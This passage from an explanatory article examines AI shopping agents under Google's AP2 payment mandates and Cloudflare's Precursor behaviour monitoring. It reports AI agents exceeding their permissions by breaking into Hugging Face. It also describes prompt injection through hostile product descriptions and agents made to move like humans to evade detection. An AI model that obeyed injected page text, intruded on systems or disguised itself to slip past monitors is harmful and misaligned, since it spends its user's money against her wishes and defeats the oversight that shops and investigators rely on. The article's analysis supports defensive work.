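2. A separate approval screen, which a language model should not control, shows her those limits. She approves them, and the system signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so a different agent can't use them. She goes to work.
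3. The agent visits one of the shops with signed requests. The shop verifies the operator's signature, checks its own policy on agents, and lets the agent in.
4. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the final checkout for one kettle at $54, including delivery.
5. The agent creates closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Both contain the same hash of the shop's signed checkout, so nobody can apply the payment to a different basket.
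6. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate against her limits and issues a payment token. The shop checks the checkout mandate.
7. The payment processor takes the $54, and the system issues receipts for the checkout and the payment.

If she stays at her computer, she can approve the finished basket instead. She then sees which kettle the agent chose before she pays.

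These records would help in several kinds of dispute. If she later claimed that she had never let an agent shop for her, the open mandates would be good evidence against her. If the agent tried to spend $75, the payment should fail at the sixth step. However, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine and built their own test version, so nobody knows yet how well AP2 handles real disputes.

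### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

Suppose the $54 kettle is a travel model that holds two cups. The woman had told the agent that she needed a kettle for a family of five, but the agent included only an electric kettle and a price in the draft mandates. The operator's signature is genuine, the shop admits agents, and the purchase is within the limits. Someone has to compare the basket with what she originally asked for to find the mistake.

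She might have noticed the omission on the approval screen, but people often approve without reading closely. A vaguer mandate would help even less. If she had approved "a good kettle" with no maximum price, a $400 one might well have qualified.

An agent can also follow hostile instructions on a page. A dishonest seller could put instructions for shopping agents in a product description, an attack known as prompt injection. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that AP2's own security document calls preventing this "infeasible" and requires designers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

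Spending limits do help. If hostile text steers the agent to a $59 kettle worth $15, the woman loses $44, but her $60 limit keeps her from losing $600. A standing permission exposes more money. If she lets an agent spend up to $100 a week on groceries for a year, the limits allow $5,200 of bad purchases, though she would presumably notice sooner.

Somebody has to set the limits, though. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* found that Google's sample agent for absent customers fills in a list of permitted shops and a price range, but the sample for customers who are present leaves its limits empty. A customer who checks the final basket needs them less. But no spending limit stops an agent from revealing personal information to a shop.

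Aviv and colleagues cataloged 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. They demonstrated all eight, and countermeasures, on their test system. They concluded that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the customer's intent if someone has already manipulated the information the agent used. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) identified the same gap in AP2's first version, which controlled what an agent could execute but not how it decided. Experiments like these show that an attack can work, but not how often customers will encounter one.

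A fraudster can deceive the person who signs a mandate as well as the agent that acts on it. A fake landlord who persuades a tenant to transfer a deposit could just as easily persuade her to sign a mandate for it. The mandate would be genuine and specific, and the payment would be within its limits, but she would still have lost her money to a criminal.

Finally, an agent may do something that neither its user nor a hostile outsider asked for. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators knew whose agents they were but had to infer the agents' motives from records of their reasoning, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The evaluation organization METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehavior and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's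 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these investigations would cover the "motives" involved and how training and deployment had produced them.

Records of an agent's reasoning are useful evidence, but they may leave out something that influenced its actions. A shop usually can't read them anyway, because they belong to the agent's operator, so it has only the agent's conduct on the shop's pages as evidence.

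### Conduct over a whole visit

Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, sells a tool called Precursor that monitors behavior throughout a visit. In their 2026 account of the company's approach, *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore distinguish risk from trust. Risk is how likely a particular action is to be harmful, which can change from moment to moment, while trust builds up over time from a visitor's reputation. Their example is someone who rings a doorbell repeatedly late at night, which is alarming until the door camera shows a best friend who lives next door.

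Suppose 1 in 100 visits from unknown agents is abusive, compared with 1 in 10,000 from agents whose operator has a good record. Suppose also that sudden bursts of very fast page requests are 20 times as common in abusive visits as in honest ones. If an agent of each kind produces such a burst, the chance of abuse rises to about 17% for the unknown agent, but only to 0.2% for the one whose operator has a good record. A shop might reasonably stop the first and leave the second alone.

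To keep a record of how an operator's customers behave, a shop has to know which visitors come from that operator, and signed requests are most useful for this. Cloudflare grants its "Verified" status to bots whose operators identify them honestly and don't abuse the trust they have earned, and it can revoke that status. But a record describes an operator's customers as a group, so a thief who signs up with a respected operator benefits from the good behavior of its other customers.

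Lee and Elmore report that, over one 24-hour period, Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones, which are roughly websites. They found that behavior often shifted from human to agent and back during a single visit, and that suspicious behavior often occurred partway through. A puzzle at the start of the visit would miss both. They don't say how often these things happened, and Cloudflare has a product to sell, but the finding is plausible. The woman might enjoy choosing a kettle and leave only the tedious typing of her address to an agent, in which case it would make little sense to call the whole visit human or automated.

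The company describes Precursor as a trust-based tool, but the signals it demonstrates publicly mostly concern automation, such as how a visitor's cursor accelerates, corrects itself and keeps a rhythm. These signals may show when an agent took over, but a criminal who moves the mouse himself will look human. A visitor's other actions are better evidence of purpose. For example, changing the delivery address and then trying fifty gift card numbers should worry the shop whether a person or an agent does it.

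Independent research supports part of Cloudflare's case. Wang and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website that recorded how visitors behaved, then had seven AI browsing agents and a group of people book flights, shop and use a forum. Technical browser details were of limited use when several agents shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) cites earlier research that also found behavior more informative than browser details.

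Wang and Vekaria's system detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. Seven agents is a small sample, and the study, published in May 2026, probably predates Precursor. Developers can also make their agents move more like people, although Cloudflare hopes that keeping this up over many pages won't be worthwhile.

Neither study shows that cursor movements can separate honest visits from harmful ones. The seven agents were doing everyday tasks, so a site that blocked everything Wang and Vekaria's system detected would have blocked seven harmless agents. To test for abuse, researchers would need records of many visits and of which ones later led to fraud, stolen accounts or complaints. They would also need to check the error rate for people who use assistive software or a keyboard instead of a mouse, since their movements may look unusual too.

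The harm from a mistake depends on what the site does next. Cloudflare planned several responses for late 2026. One puts useful agents, such as shopping assistants, in a queue when a site is busy. Another serves unauthorized bots fake content, including false prices and stock levels. If the shop mistakenly queues the woman's agent, she may get her kettle a little later. If it mistakenly gives the agent a false price of $90, the agent will report that the kettle is over her limit, and she will probably buy one somewhere else.
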